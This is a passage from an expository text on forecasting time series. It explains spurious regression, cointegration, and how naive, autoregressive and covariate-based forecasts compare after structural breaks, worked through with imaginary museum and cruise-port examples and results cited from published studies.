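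The retention rule also assumes that the t-ratio has its usual distribution, which fails when the series contain unit roots. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. They rejected the hypothesis of no relationship at the 5% level in about three-quarters of 100 trials. The t-ratio averaged 4.5 in absolute value, compared with the 0.8 predicted by standard theory. They calculated that the cut-off would need to be about 11.2 instead of 2 to give a false-positive rate of 5%.

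Fifty observations may contain only a few long swings, so two unrelated series will often move together, or in opposite directions, by chance. The standard error formula treats each observation as new evidence, which makes the estimate look far too precise. Giles (2015) explains in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* that more data makes the problem worse. Phillips supplied the theory for this result in 1986.

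Extra covariates also make the fit look better. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated random walks as covariates, their test indicated a relationship in 96% of trials, and the regressions seemed to explain 59% of the target's variance on average. When they used changes from one period to the next instead of levels, the figures fell to 6% and about 1%.

A regression like this forecasts badly even though it fits well. With one unrelated covariate and 50 observations, its residuals (the gaps between the target and the fitted values) have on average about five times the variance of a single step of the random walk. The naive forecast's error is only that one step. Strong correlation between successive residuals is a warning sign, and Granger and Newbold concluded that an equation with this feature is wrong however well it fits.

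Their main practical advice was to model changes as well as levels and compare the results. In Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, for example, GDP seems to explain 94% of the variation in attendance at American League baseball games when the regression uses levels, but it explains only 0.5% when the regression uses changes.

### Cointegration

Differencing removes most spurious relationships, but it can also discard a genuine one. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, call series cointegrated if each becomes stationary only after differencing but some weighted combination of them is stationary without it. The series wander but do not drift apart indefinitely, so a gap between them today helps to predict where at least one of them will go.

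In *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1996) calculate how much a covariate helps in a simple case, which can be illustrated with coffee prices. The wholesale price follows a random walk whose monthly steps have variance 1. The retail price equals the wholesale price plus a fixed margin and temporary noise, also with variance 1. A forecaster who knows this relationship predicts a retail price equal to today's wholesale price plus the margin. The naive forecast is today's retail price, so it carries today's noise forward as if it were permanent. The best univariate model, a weighted average of past retail prices, removes part of the noise.

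| Months ahead | MSFE with wholesale price | Best univariate MSFE | Naive MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.62 | 3 |
| 12 | 13 | 13.62 | 14 |
| 50 | 51 | 51.62 | 52 |

The covariate lowers the MSFE of the retail price forecast by the same amount at every horizon, 0.62 against the univariate model and 1 against the naive forecast. The unpredictable steps in the wholesale price accumulate as the horizon lengthens, so the percentage gain over the naive forecast falls from 33% at one month to 2% at fifty. Knowing the retail price does not improve the wholesale price forecast, because the wholesale price is a random walk whatever retailers do.

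When the deviation from the usual margin shrinks slowly, the largest gain comes at a later horizon. Suppose the deviation has a persistence of 0.9 and a variance of 10. Only a tenth of it disappears in one month, and the MSFE relative to the naive forecast is 0.97. By twelve months, most of the deviation has disappeared and the ratio is 0.80. The ratio then rises to 0.86 at fifty months and 0.95 at two hundred.

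This contradicts the common 1990s belief that cointegration helps mainly at long horizons. The belief rested partly on simulations by Engle and Yoo (1987), in which a cointegrated model increasingly outperformed a vector autoregression in levels as the horizon grew. A vector autoregression predicts each series from the past values of all of them. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that the version in levels has to estimate the series' persistence, so it has the same downward bias as the AR(1) close to a unit root, and its forecasts wrongly return to a mean. When they ran a vector autoregression in changes, which leaves out cointegration but avoids this problem, it did as well as the cointegrated model at long horizons.

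The long-run link still helps forecast the gap itself at any horizon. In the first coffee example, forecasts of the retailer's margin that use the link have an error variance of 1. Forecasting the two prices separately and subtracting gives an error variance of 1.62, however far ahead the forecast.

Using actual data, *Assessing forecast performance in a cointegrated system* (Hoffman and Rasche, 1996) found that cointegration improved only some forecasts, generally at longer horizons, and that the gain depended on how the data were transformed. Its comparisons included a vector autoregression in levels, so some of the long-horizon gain may have come from imposing unit roots rather than cointegration. Christoffersen and Diebold cite the same study as evidence that cointegration does little to improve long-horizon accuracy.

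## Why does the naive forecast do well after a structural break?

After a location shift, the latest value of a series already reflects part of the move to the new mean. The naive forecast uses only that value, so its errors shrink within a few periods. An AR(1) fitted before the shift keeps predicting a return to the old mean.

### The two forecasts after a shift in the mean

Suppose the museum opens a new wing just after period $T$, and its mean quarterly attendance rises from 11 to 21 thousand. Persistence stays at 0.5, the shocks have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 thousand, and there are no seasons. With $d$ for the size of the shift, here 10, attendance in the first quarter after the opening is

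$$y_{T+1} = (\mu+d) + \phi\,(y_T-\mu-d) + \varepsilon_{T+1} = \mu + \phi\,(y_T-\mu) + (1-\phi)\,d + \varepsilon_{T+1}$$

The AR(1) forecast is $\mu + \phi(y_T-\mu)$, so its error is $(1-\phi)d$ plus the shock. The same equation links every later pair of quarters. The bias therefore stays at $(1-\phi)d$, or 5 thousand visitors, until the forecaster re-estimates the model. This gives an MSFE of

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{AR(1)}} = (1-\phi)^2d^2 + \sigma^2 = 25 + 1 = 26$$

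Attendance does not jump straight to its new mean. It closes half of the remaining gap each quarter, so if it started at the old mean, its expected value $k$ quarters after the opening is $\mu + (1-\phi^k)d$. The naive error is the change from one quarter to the next. Its bias is therefore $\phi^{k-1}(1-\phi)d$, which is $(1-\phi)d$ in the first quarter, $\phi(1-\phi)d$ in the next and $\phi^2(1-\phi)d$ after that. The variance of the naive error is $2\sigma^2/(1+\phi)$, the same as without a break, which gives

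$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{naive}} = \phi^{2(k-1)}(1-\phi)^2d^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\phi}$$

| Quarter after opening | Expected attendance | Average AR(1) forecast | Average naive forecast | AR(1) MSFE | Naive MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 26 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 16 | 26 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 19.75 | 14.75 | 18.5 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.38 | 15.38 | 19.75 | 26 | 1.7 |

At the end of the first quarter, the AR(1) model forecasts that attendance will fall from 16 thousand to 13.5 thousand, but it will probably rise to 18.5 thousand. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, points out that forecasts often move in the opposite direction to the data after such a shift.

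The AR(1)'s bias grows with the horizon. For a forecast $h$ periods ahead it is $(1-\phi^h)d$, however long ago the shift happened. The naive forecast's bias is $\phi^k(1-\phi^h)d$, where $k$ is now the number of observations since the shift, so it still fades as $k$ grows. In Hendry's example, based on UK money holdings, a tenth of any gap from equilibrium closes each period, the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5%, and the equilibrium moves by the equivalent of half the money stock. A model that keeps the old equilibrium is off by 5% one period ahead and by nearly 50% at long horizons.

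### How large the shift has to be

In the first period after a shift, the two forecasts have the same bias and the naive forecast has the larger variance, so it does slightly worse. One period later, it has the lower MSFE when

$$\phi^2(1-\phi)^2d^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\phi} < (1-\phi)^2d^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad |d| > \frac{\sigma}{1-\phi^2}$$

For the museum, the threshold is 1.33 thousand visitors. At $\phi = 0.9$, the threshold rises to 5.3 times $\sigma$. The AR(1) then pulls its forecasts only weakly towards the old mean, and the series takes longer to reach the new mean, so the naive forecast's errors last longer.

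If the forecaster never updates the AR(1), the threshold falls over time towards $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$, the standard deviation of the series around its mean. The naive forecast never gains the advantage after a smaller shift.

Whether real shifts are large enough depends on which quantity changes. Hendry calculates that doubling an economy's growth rate from 2.5% to 5% a year would change the quarterly rate by only 0.4 times a typical $\sigma$. But a change in the long-run ratio of consumption to income could plausibly be 3 to 10 times $\sigma$.

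### Why models with covariates fail too

Subtracting the previous value from both sides of the AR(1) equation gives

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -(1-\phi)\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

Econometricians call this an equilibrium-correction model because it predicts that the series will close part of its gap to $\mu$. Clements and Hendry show that any model of this kind makes systematic errors when the equilibrium moves. The class includes most regressions, vector autoregressions and cointegrated systems. In the coffee example, if retailers permanently raised their margin, a model with the old margin would keep predicting a fall in the retail price relative to the wholesale price.

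A covariate does not remove the problem. Suppose the true equation before the break is

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \beta\,(x_t-\kappa) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\kappa$ is the covariate's mean. If $\mu$ rises by $d$ and nothing else changes, the bias is again $(1-\phi)d$. The forecaster may have the right coefficients and know every future value of $x$, but this makes no difference to the bias. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, make the same point about models that match the pre-break process exactly. The exception is a covariate that itself accounts for the shift, such as the museum's floor space.

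For example, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the UK's official economic forecasts, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its rate before the financial crisis, but productivity stayed well below those forecasts. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) describes the errors since 2010 as large and systematic.

A change in the parameters does much less damage if the mean stays put. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, illustrate this with simulated series of 50 observations. Each series depends on its own previous value and one covariate, and they halve the persistence from 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods. They then vary the intercept and the covariate's mean:

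| Intercept | Covariate's mean | Target's long-run mean, before and during the break | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | Slight |
| 10 | 0 | 50 → 17 | Severe bias |
| 0 | 10 | 50 → 17 | Severe bias |
| 10, then 50 | 10 | 100 → 100 | No visible failure |

In the third case, the forecasts fail even though they use the right equation for the period before the break and the covariate's actual future values. In the fourth, the model omits the covariate, and the intercept and persistence both change, but the forecasts still do well because these changes leave the mean at 100.

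Halving the persistence raises the MSFE far more when it also shifts the mean. With a mean of zero, it adds about 0.9 to an MSFE of 1 in the first period, and a forecaster looking at the errors would easily miss the change. When the same change in persistence lowers the mean from 50 to 17, the first forecast is on average 20 too high, which adds about 400.

### How the true model can lose

Yoon (1998), in *Forecasting with structural change*, showed that the no-change forecast can have a lower MSFE than the true model when there is structural change. A forecast equal to the correct expected value has the lowest possible MSFE, but a model that was true before the shift no longer gives that value after it. In the museum example, the AR(1) with a mean of 11 was correct until the new wing opened.

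According to *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999), forecasts from the true model can have a higher mean squared forecast error (MSFE) than a random walk, even when that model allows for switches between regimes. This can happen when the forecaster misjudges which regime the series is in. Suppose a series has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ around a mean that occasionally switches between two levels $5\sigma$ apart. Between switches, the naive forecast has an MSFE of $2\sigma^2$. A forecaster who knows both levels exactly, but picks the wrong one with probability $p$, has an MSFE of $\sigma^2 + 25p\,\sigma^2$, so the naive forecast is better if $p$ is above 4%.

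The naive forecast avoids this judgement. Clements and Hendry explain that forecasting from the latest data helps because they come from the process as it now is, so they already include the effects of its new parameters and of any variables the forecaster left out. Replacing the mean in the AR(1) formula with $y_T$ also gives the naive forecast, $y_T + \phi^h(y_T-y_T) = y_T$, whatever the persistence. In *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022) accordingly interpret naive forecasts as local estimates of the long-run relationship, which adapt quickly but have a higher error variance.

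Re-estimating an AR(1) across a break can make its forecasts close to naive ones. Suppose the museum's forecaster has a long record, half from before the wing opened and half from after, and fits a single mean of about 16 thousand to all of it. Attendance is above that mean throughout one half and below it throughout the other, so deviations look very persistent. The estimate of $\phi$ is about 0.975, although the true value is 0.5 in both halves. From an attendance of 21 thousand, the model forecasts 20.9 thousand for the next quarter, almost the same as the naive forecast.

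Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, offer this explanation for a puzzling result with monthly UK GDP. They fitted an AR(1) to data from 2019 and 2020, which include the Covid lockdowns, and forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. When they added terms for the sudden falls and recoveries, the fit improved greatly but the forecasts became much worse.

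Castle and colleagues compared the two baselines on UK GDP growth during the 2008 financial crisis. They fitted models to data up to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. The autoregression's forecasts were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average, compared with 0.11 for the naive forecasts. But the naive forecast's MSFE was only 4% lower than the autoregression's, because its errors were still large in both directions. For quarterly growth, its MSFE was 50% lower. A vector autoregression that added inflation and interest rates did worse than the plain autoregression on both measures of growth. These results come from a single recession, with about fourteen forecasts per model.

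### When the naive forecast loses

The naive forecast does not predict a break. If the museum's forecaster publishes a figure before the wing opens, both methods will miss the rise by the same amount on average. The naive forecast does better only once the first figures after the shift are available.

The naive forecast also carries one-off changes forward. Suppose a free-entry week brings in an extra 4 thousand visitors, none of whom would have come otherwise or will come again. The naive forecast is 4 thousand too low that quarter and 4 thousand too high the next, which adds $16 + 16 = 32$ to the sum of squared errors. Predicting the mean adds only the first 16. The AR(1) carries half the extra visitors forward, so it adds $16 + 4 = 20$. A mistake in the latest figure also goes into the naive forecast in full. Castle and colleagues note that a break with only one observation after it looks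 the same as a measurement error. The forecaster therefore cannot tell from that observation whether to follow the new value as a break or discount it as an error.

The naive forecast also does poorly when a break is temporary. In Hendry and Mizon's simulation with a mean of 50, the persistence returns to 0.8 after five periods. The old model is then correct again, so its bias disappears immediately. A naive forecast would be about 6.6 too low in the first period of the recovery and 5.3 too low in the next.

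The naive forecast does worse when regimes switch often, because it carries the current regime forward and is soon out of date. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts with an ideal one based on the process that generated the data. When regimes switched rapidly, the naive forecast's distance from the ideal rose by 0.104, compared with 0.003 for an autoregression.

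The seasonal naive forecast had an even larger increase, of 0.182, and it generally adapts more slowly because it uses older values. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated monthly series by adding a single level shift to otherwise identical data. The shift affected the seasonal naive forecast only if it fell within the last season. For the museum, a seasonal naive forecast would therefore keep using pre-opening figures for a full year after the opening.

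Even when breaks are permanent, they may be too rare or too small to justify always using the naive forecast. In quiet periods with $\phi = 0.5$, its MSFE is 1.33, compared with 1 for an AR(1) with known parameters. Castle and colleagues compare this kind of extra error to an insurance premium. Suppose the forecaster corrects the AR(1) four quarters after each shift. Over those quarters, a shift of 10 thousand visitors gives total squared errors of about 104 for the AR(1) and 38.5 for the naive forecast. The difference of 65.5 would offset the naive forecast's extra 0.33 per quarter over nearly 200 quiet quarters, or 50 years. For a shift of 2 thousand, the difference is only about 1.3, enough to offset four quiet quarters.

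The naive forecast can be less accurate than a model with covariates when no shift occurs, as it was for British unemployment after the financial crisis. GDP fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Castle and colleagues forecast unemployment one year ahead for 2009 to 2014, using a model that included interest rates, inflation and growth and allowed for past breaks. The model's MSFE was 37% lower than the naive forecast's, although this comparison rests on only six forecasts. For 1944 to 1949, when unemployment did shift, the naive forecast was one of the two best methods.

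Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, found a similar contrast using AutoARIMA, a program that chooses among models that use a series' past values and errors. On 59 monthly series from a forecasting competition, the square root of its MSFE was typically 23% lower than the naive forecast's one month ahead. On US unemployment from 2010 to 2025, it was 17% higher one month ahead and 40% higher at twelve months. Those errors come mostly from the jump in unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020, so the result depends heavily on one episode.

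Structural breaks are common in economic data, and *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* found breaks that mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series it examined. Whether breaks justify the naive forecast depends on their size as well as their frequency. In the museum example, shifts of 2 thousand visitors would have to occur every couple of years to justify it, but shifts of 10 thousand only about twice a century.

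## When does a structural break make a covariate worth adding?

A structural break makes a covariate worth adding mainly when the break shifts the covariate's mean, this shifts the target's mean, and the forecaster learns the covariate's new level in time. If the break instead changes the constant, the persistence or the covariate's effect, forecasts with and without the covariate have the same bias.

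### Which breaks a covariate accounts for

Take another imaginary museum, next to a cruise port. Its quarterly attendance in thousands, $y_t$, follows the covariate equation from earlier:

$$y_t = c + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \beta\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of cruise ships that dock in the quarter. With $c = 5$, $\phi = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ and an average of $\kappa = 10$ ships, average attendance is $\mu = (c+\beta\kappa)/(1-\phi) = 50$ thousand.

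Now let any of the parameters change just after the forecast origin, and mark the new values with an asterisk. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, derive the forecast errors for systems of many variables. With one target and one covariate, their result is short. A forecaster who knows the old parameters and next quarter's ship count predicts $c + \phi y_T + \beta x_{T+1}$, and the bias is

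$$B = (c^*-c) + (\phi^*-\phi)\,\mu + (\beta^*-\beta)\,\kappa^*$$

A forecaster who leaves the ships out uses an AR(1) that returns to the old mean, with a bias of

$$B + \beta\,(\kappa^*-\kappa)$$

Leaving out the covariate adds a bias of $\beta$ times the shift in its mean. If its mean is constant, leaving out the covariate adds no bias but makes the errors more variable.

| Change just after the forecast origin | Bias without the ship count (thousands) | Bias with the ship count known in advance |
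|---|---|---|
| An entry charge lowers $c$ from 5 to 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Larger ships raise $\beta$ from 2 to 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| A new terminal raises the average number of ships from 10 to 15 | 10 | 0 |

The forecaster usually has to use a forecast of the ship count, $\hat{x}_{T+1}$. The bias is then $B + \beta\,(\kappa^* - \text{E}[\hat{x}_{T+1}])$, where E is the average value. If only the covariate's mean has shifted, including the covariate reduces the bias only when its forecast is closer to the new mean than the old mean is. When the average rises from 10 ships to 15, any forecast between 10 and 20 reduces the bias. A forecast of 13 ships leaves a bias of 4 thousand visitors. A forecast of 22 makes the attendance forecast 14 thousand too high, a larger error than the 10 thousand from ignoring ships.

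The AR(1) can also beat a forecast that uses the covariate if two breaks coincide. Suppose the museum loses a contract with a coach company in the quarter the terminal opens, and $c$ falls by 10. Average attendance stays at 50 thousand. The AR(1) is still right on average, but a forecaster who uses the exact ship count predicts 10 thousand too many visitors.

Hendry and Mizon show that the same conclusions hold for forecasts several periods ahead and when the target's past influences the covariate. In an artificial sample, as in their 2012 simulations, a change in persistence made the forecasts fail when the covariate's mean was not zero. Including the covariate's true future values in the model reduced the failure only slightly.

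The taxonomy in the title lists everything that can contribute to a forecast error, with 19 terms when the forecaster must estimate the parameters and forecast the covariate. Only a few cause bias: a shift in the target's mean or the covariate's mean, a poor forecast of the covariate's new mean, a wrong estimate of the target's old mean, and a mistake in the latest figure. The other terms mostly add variance. Hendry and Mizon consider it nearly impossible to trace an error back to its source, so a forecaster cannot conclude from a run of large errors alone that a covariate is missing.

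### The baselines and the covariate after a shift

We can use the new terminal for a comparison with the two baselines. Suppose the number of ships varies independently from quarter to quarter around its mean, with a variance of 1, and the attendance shocks also have a variance of 1. The terminal raises the mean number of ships, measured from the old average, from 0 to 5. Mean attendance eventually rises by $2 \times 5/(1-0.5) = 20$ thousand, closing half of the remaining gap each quarter.

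The AR(1)'s shock includes the variation in ships, so the shock's variance is $2^2 \times 1 + 1 = 5$. The AR(1) forecast's bias stays at 10 thousand, so its MSFE is $100 + 5 = 105$. The naive forecast's bias halves each quarter, from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and its error variance is $2 \times 5/1.5 = 6.7$.

One forecaster with the covariate model uses the latest ship count as the forecast of the next one. The error is then $2\,(x_{T+1}-x_T) + \varepsilon_{T+1}$, and its variance is $4 \times 2 + 1 = 9$. The forecast has a bias of 10 only in the first quarter, before any count from the new terminal is available. Another forecaster knows the next count in advance from the port's berth schedule, so the only error is the attendance shock $\varepsilon_{T+1}$.

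| MSFE one quarter ahead | Before the shift | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Naive | 6.7 | 106.7 | 31.7 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Covariate model, latest ship count | 9 | 109 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Covariate model, ship count known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first quarter, only the berth schedule helps. The model with the latest ship count has its largest advantage over the naive forecast in the second quarter, when its MSFE is 9, compared with 31.7 for the naive forecast. By the fourth quarter the naive forecast is more accurate again, because attendance has nearly reached its new mean and the latest ship count is a noisy predictor of the next one. By the fifteenth quarter, the naive forecast has the lower total squared error since the opening. A forecaster who had to choose one of the two permanently would prefer the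 covariate model only if shifts of this size occurred at least every 14 quarters.

The advantage lasts longer when the covariate is easier to forecast. If the number of ships had a persistence of 0.9 around its mean, with the same variance, the latest count would be a much better forecast of the next. The covariate model would then stay ahead even after attendance had settled, with an MSFE of 1.8 against 2.3 for the naive forecast.

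The covariate model's advantage is also larger at longer horizons. If the forecaster has one quarter's figures from after the opening and forecasts attendance four quarters later, the naive forecast has an MSFE of about 100 because it repeats a figure that includes only half of the rise. The MSFE is about 21 for the covariate model and about 358 for the AR(1). In quiet times, the AR(1) has the lowest MSFE at this horizon, about 6.6, compared with about 12.5 for the naive forecast and 21 for the covariate model.

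*A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (2017) advises forecasters to leave out explanatory variables that they can forecast only badly. The port example supports this advice before the shift, when using the latest ship count as the forecast of ships raises the MSFE from the AR(1)'s 5 to 9. From the second quarter after the shift, the same crude forecast lowers the MSFE from 105 to 9. Using the old average number of ships instead gains nothing, because the covariate model then gives exactly the AR(1) forecast.

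### Co-breaking

Two series co-break if each has a location shift but some weighted combination of them does not. In the port example, average attendance rises by 20 thousand and the average number of ships by 5, so attendance in thousands minus four times the number of ships keeps its old mean. Co-breaking resembles cointegration, in which a combination of series removes accumulated shocks. A covariate that co-breaks with the target explains the target's shift, as floor space did when the first museum closed a wing. Hendry and Mizon note that the two means move together in this way only if the other parameters stay constant when the covariate shifts.

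A covariate can be correlated with the target for years and still not co-break with it. Castle and Hendry, in *Model Selection in Under-specified Equations Facing Breaks*, analyse a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose sunshine brings both local visitors to the museum and more ships. An extra ship and an extra unit of sunshine each raise attendance by 1,000, and each extra ship tends to come with an extra half unit of sunshine. A regression of attendance on ships alone then gives a coefficient of 1,500 per ship, because the coefficient includes part of the effect of sunshine.

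If average sunshine rises by 5 units and the average number of ships stays the same, attendance rises by 5 thousand. The forecasts are then 5 thousand too low despite the correlation, because the ship count hasn't changed. If a new terminal brings 5 more ships but no more sunshine, attendance also rises by 5 thousand, but the model predicts a rise of 7.5 thousand. This error of 2.5 thousand is half of what it would be without the ship count. If the effect borrowed from sunshine were larger than the ships' own effect, the model would do better without the ship count.

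A past shift in the covariate also makes $\beta$ easier to estimate because, as Castle and Hendry note, shifts in the included variables add information when the model is correct. If the average number of ships rises by 5 halfway through a sample, the variance of $x$ over the whole sample rises from 1 to $1 + 0.25 \times 25 = 7.25$. Under the retention rule for constant relationships, with 100 observations and a shock variance of 1, the smallest coefficient worth estimating falls from 0.1 to about 0.04. If the model wrongly omits sunshine, however, the shift also changes the estimated effect, which falls from 1.5 to about 1.07 over the full sample because most of the variation in ships now comes from the terminal.

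### How much a break raises the stakes

In the 2021 journal version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle and colleagues calculate how a shift in a covariate's mean affects whether to keep that covariate in the model. Their model has two covariates with a correlation of 0.5, and 50 observations. The mean of one covariate shifts by four standard deviations. The table gives the MSFE without that covariate divided by the MSFE with it. Each column corresponds to a value of the covariate's noncentrality $\psi$, which is its true coefficient divided by the coefficient's standard error.

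| Situation | $\psi = 0$ | $\psi = 1$ | $\psi = 2$ | $\psi = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, covariates known in advance | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| Shift in the forecast period, covariates known in advance | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 5.58 |
| Shift in the forecast period, covariates forecast by their old means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift one period earlier, covariates forecast by their latest values | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 2.08 |

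The break-even point stays close to $\psi = 1$ with or without a shift, but a wrong choice on either side of it can raise the MSFE far more when there is a shift. Omitting a strong covariate ($\psi = 4$) raises the MSFE by 30% without a shift and to more than five times its level when a known shift occurs. Including an irrelevant covariate raises the MSFE by only about 2% without a shift, but by about 40% when that covariate shifts.

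Adding a covariate can make the forecast worse because its coefficient is estimated with error, and the forecast multiplies that error by the covariate's deviation from its mean. If the covariate jumps by $d$ standard deviations, the expected squared deviation, in units of the covariate's variance, rises from 1 to $1+d^2$. A jump of four standard deviations therefore makes the expected squared forecast error from estimating the coefficient about 17 times as large.

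If the shift comes in the forecast period and the forecaster uses the covariates' old means, it hardly matters whether the model includes the covariates. The unforeseen shift has a large and nearly equal effect on the forecasts with and without them.

### Simulations with many covariates

Castle and colleagues also simulated larger models in which the target depends on its own previous value and on some of the candidate covariates. Each covariate follows an AR(1) with a constant of 2 and a persistence of 0.75, so its mean is 8. In each of the five types of break, the constant falls to −0.3, the persistence changes to 0.95 or 0.05, or both change. The old parameters return after two periods. The break affects the relevant covariates (those that influence the target), the irrelevant ones, or all of them.

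An automatic search selects covariates by significance tests, and the forecaster then has to forecast those it selects. The results below are for the most severe break. It lowers the constant to −0.3 and the persistence to 0.05, so a covariate's expected value falls from 8 to about 0 in one period. A break is "unseen" if it occurs in the period being forecast and "seen" if the forecaster already has one observation from after it.

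| MSFE | Relevant covariates break, unseen | Relevant covariates break, seen | Irrelevant covariates break, unseen | Irrelevant covariates break, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) for the target | 54.4 | 50.4 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Covariates forecast by their old averages | 54.5 | 60.2 | 1.36 | 2.59 |
| Covariates forecast by their own AR(1) | 54.5 | 18.3 | 1.26 | 2.55 |
| Covariates forecast by their latest values | 54.6 | 11.2 | 1.31 | 2.80 |
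| Covariates known in advance | 16.4 | 10.7 | 3.19 | 2.86 |

As in the port example, no method gains anything from the covariates when the forecaster doesn't know about the break in advance. Once the forecaster has one post-break observation, forecasting the relevant covariates cuts the MSFE from about 50 to between 11 and 18. Using their latest values is then almost as good as knowing their future values. In another parameter setting, using the latest values cuts the MSFE from 40 to 3.

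Even with the covariates known in advance, the MSFE for an unseen break is 16.4 after selection, because selection has dropped some covariates with real effects. Keeping every candidate lowers the MSFE to 11.4 but is much worse when only irrelevant covariates break. One period after such a break, the models that forecast the covariates have an MSFE of 5.4 to 5.5 if they keep every candidate and about 2.6 to 2.8 after selection, compared with 1.19 for the AR(1).

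With one observation from after the break, the covariates reduce squared error by between 32 and 39 units if the relevant ones have shifted. If only irrelevant ones have shifted, the covariates increase it by about 1.4 to 1.6 units, which more than doubles the error but is still a small amount. By this measure, using the covariates would beat the AR(1) even if irrelevant breaks were more than twenty times as common as relevant ones.

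The case for covariates is much weaker against the naive forecast. In the same period, the naive forecast's MSFE is about 17.6 after a break in relevant covariates. Forecasting the covariates by their own AR(1) does slightly worse, and using their latest values lowers the MSFE by only about 6 units. With that gain, the naive forecast would be the better choice once irrelevant breaks were more than four or five times as common as relevant ones.

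One period later, the naive forecast does best by a wide margin. After the most severe break in all the covariates, its MSFE is 0.21 times that of the AR(1) for the target, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 for models that forecast the covariates. Much of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the covariates' old parameters return in that period, when the target would otherwise have kept falling. If the target's persistence is 0.5, as in the 2018 version of the study, these two effects nearly cancel and the target's expected value hardly changes, as the naive forecast assumes. In the next period the target starts to recover, and the naive forecast's MSFE ratio rises to 1.64, compared with 0.86 and 1.09 for the covariate models.

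Castle and colleagues also average the results over three parameter settings and the three periods after the break becomes visible:

| MSFE relative to the AR(1) for the target | Covariates forecast by their own AR(1) | Covariates forecast by their latest values | Naive forecast of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Break in irrelevant covariates only | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
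| Break in all covariates | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The second row uses only the most severe break, while the third averages all five types, so the table overstates the relative harm of irrelevant breaks. Even so, after a relevant break, the covariates improve on the naive forecast by only 4 to 11% on average.

Covariates also help less when each one has a weak effect. In the 2018 version, Castle and colleagues used 15 candidates and 100 observations. In one experiment, five covariates had a noncentrality of 1, which is the break-even point when there is no structural break. After a visible jump in their means, forecasts that followed the covariates' recent changes had an MSFE of 2.6, compared with 4.2 for forecasts that used their old averages. With noncentralities of 4, the MSFEs were 3.4 and 48.4.

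That version also ranked eight methods across all its experiments. The AR(1) for the target had an average rank of 3.1, compared with 3.9 for the best single method that forecast the covariates. These averages depend on the mix of experiments, because the AR(1) often came first when the break was unseen or affected only irrelevant covariates, but came sixth or seventh when relevant covariates had visibly shifted.

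### Do causal variables forecast better?

Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, argue that under structural change a model with covariates will not necessarily forecast better than one that extrapolates the past, even if the covariates include the causes of the change. If the process is known and constant and the model matches it, a model with the causal variables forecasts at least as well as a purely statistical one. When the process changes and the model is wrong, nobody can prove that causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones.

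In their example, national output depends only on the exchange rate until a break, and only on the interest rate afterwards. Output in one period has no effect on output in the next. Suppose average output falls from 10 to 4 at the break. A forecaster who keeps the exchange-rate model still predicts 10 on average, which is 6 too high in every period. The naive forecast is 6 too high once and then right on average. Including the interest rate in the model before the break would not have helped, because its coefficient, estimated from the old data, would have been about zero.

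In this example the covariates' effects change, whereas in the port example the covariate's mean changes. The simulations by Castle and colleagues are similarly favourable to covariates, because every break comes through the covariates and the equation for the target never changes. They therefore show how much a covariate can help when co-breaking holds, but not how often it holds in practice. Forecasters seldom know before a break which parameter will change.

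The argument for covariates is stronger when the forecaster knows that a change is coming. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who receives the best available statistical forecast and responds with a major new policy. A model without policy variables would leave its forecast unchanged, which nobody would find credible. A model that includes the policy can estimate at least part of its effect, which the forecaster can then add to the statistical forecast. When the break is unknown, Hendry and Mizon conclude that a simple device based on recent changes may be the best available.

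The estimate reduces the bias if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect, so it does not have to be very accurate. In the port example, the terminal raises attendance by 10 thousand on average in its first quarter. Adding any figure between 0 and 20 thousand to the naive forecast therefore reduces its bias, and adding exactly 10 thousand reduces its MSFE from 106.7 to 6.7. The forecaster still needs a reason to believe that the new ships will affect attendance as the old ones did.

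## How can a covariate model be made to recover after a break?

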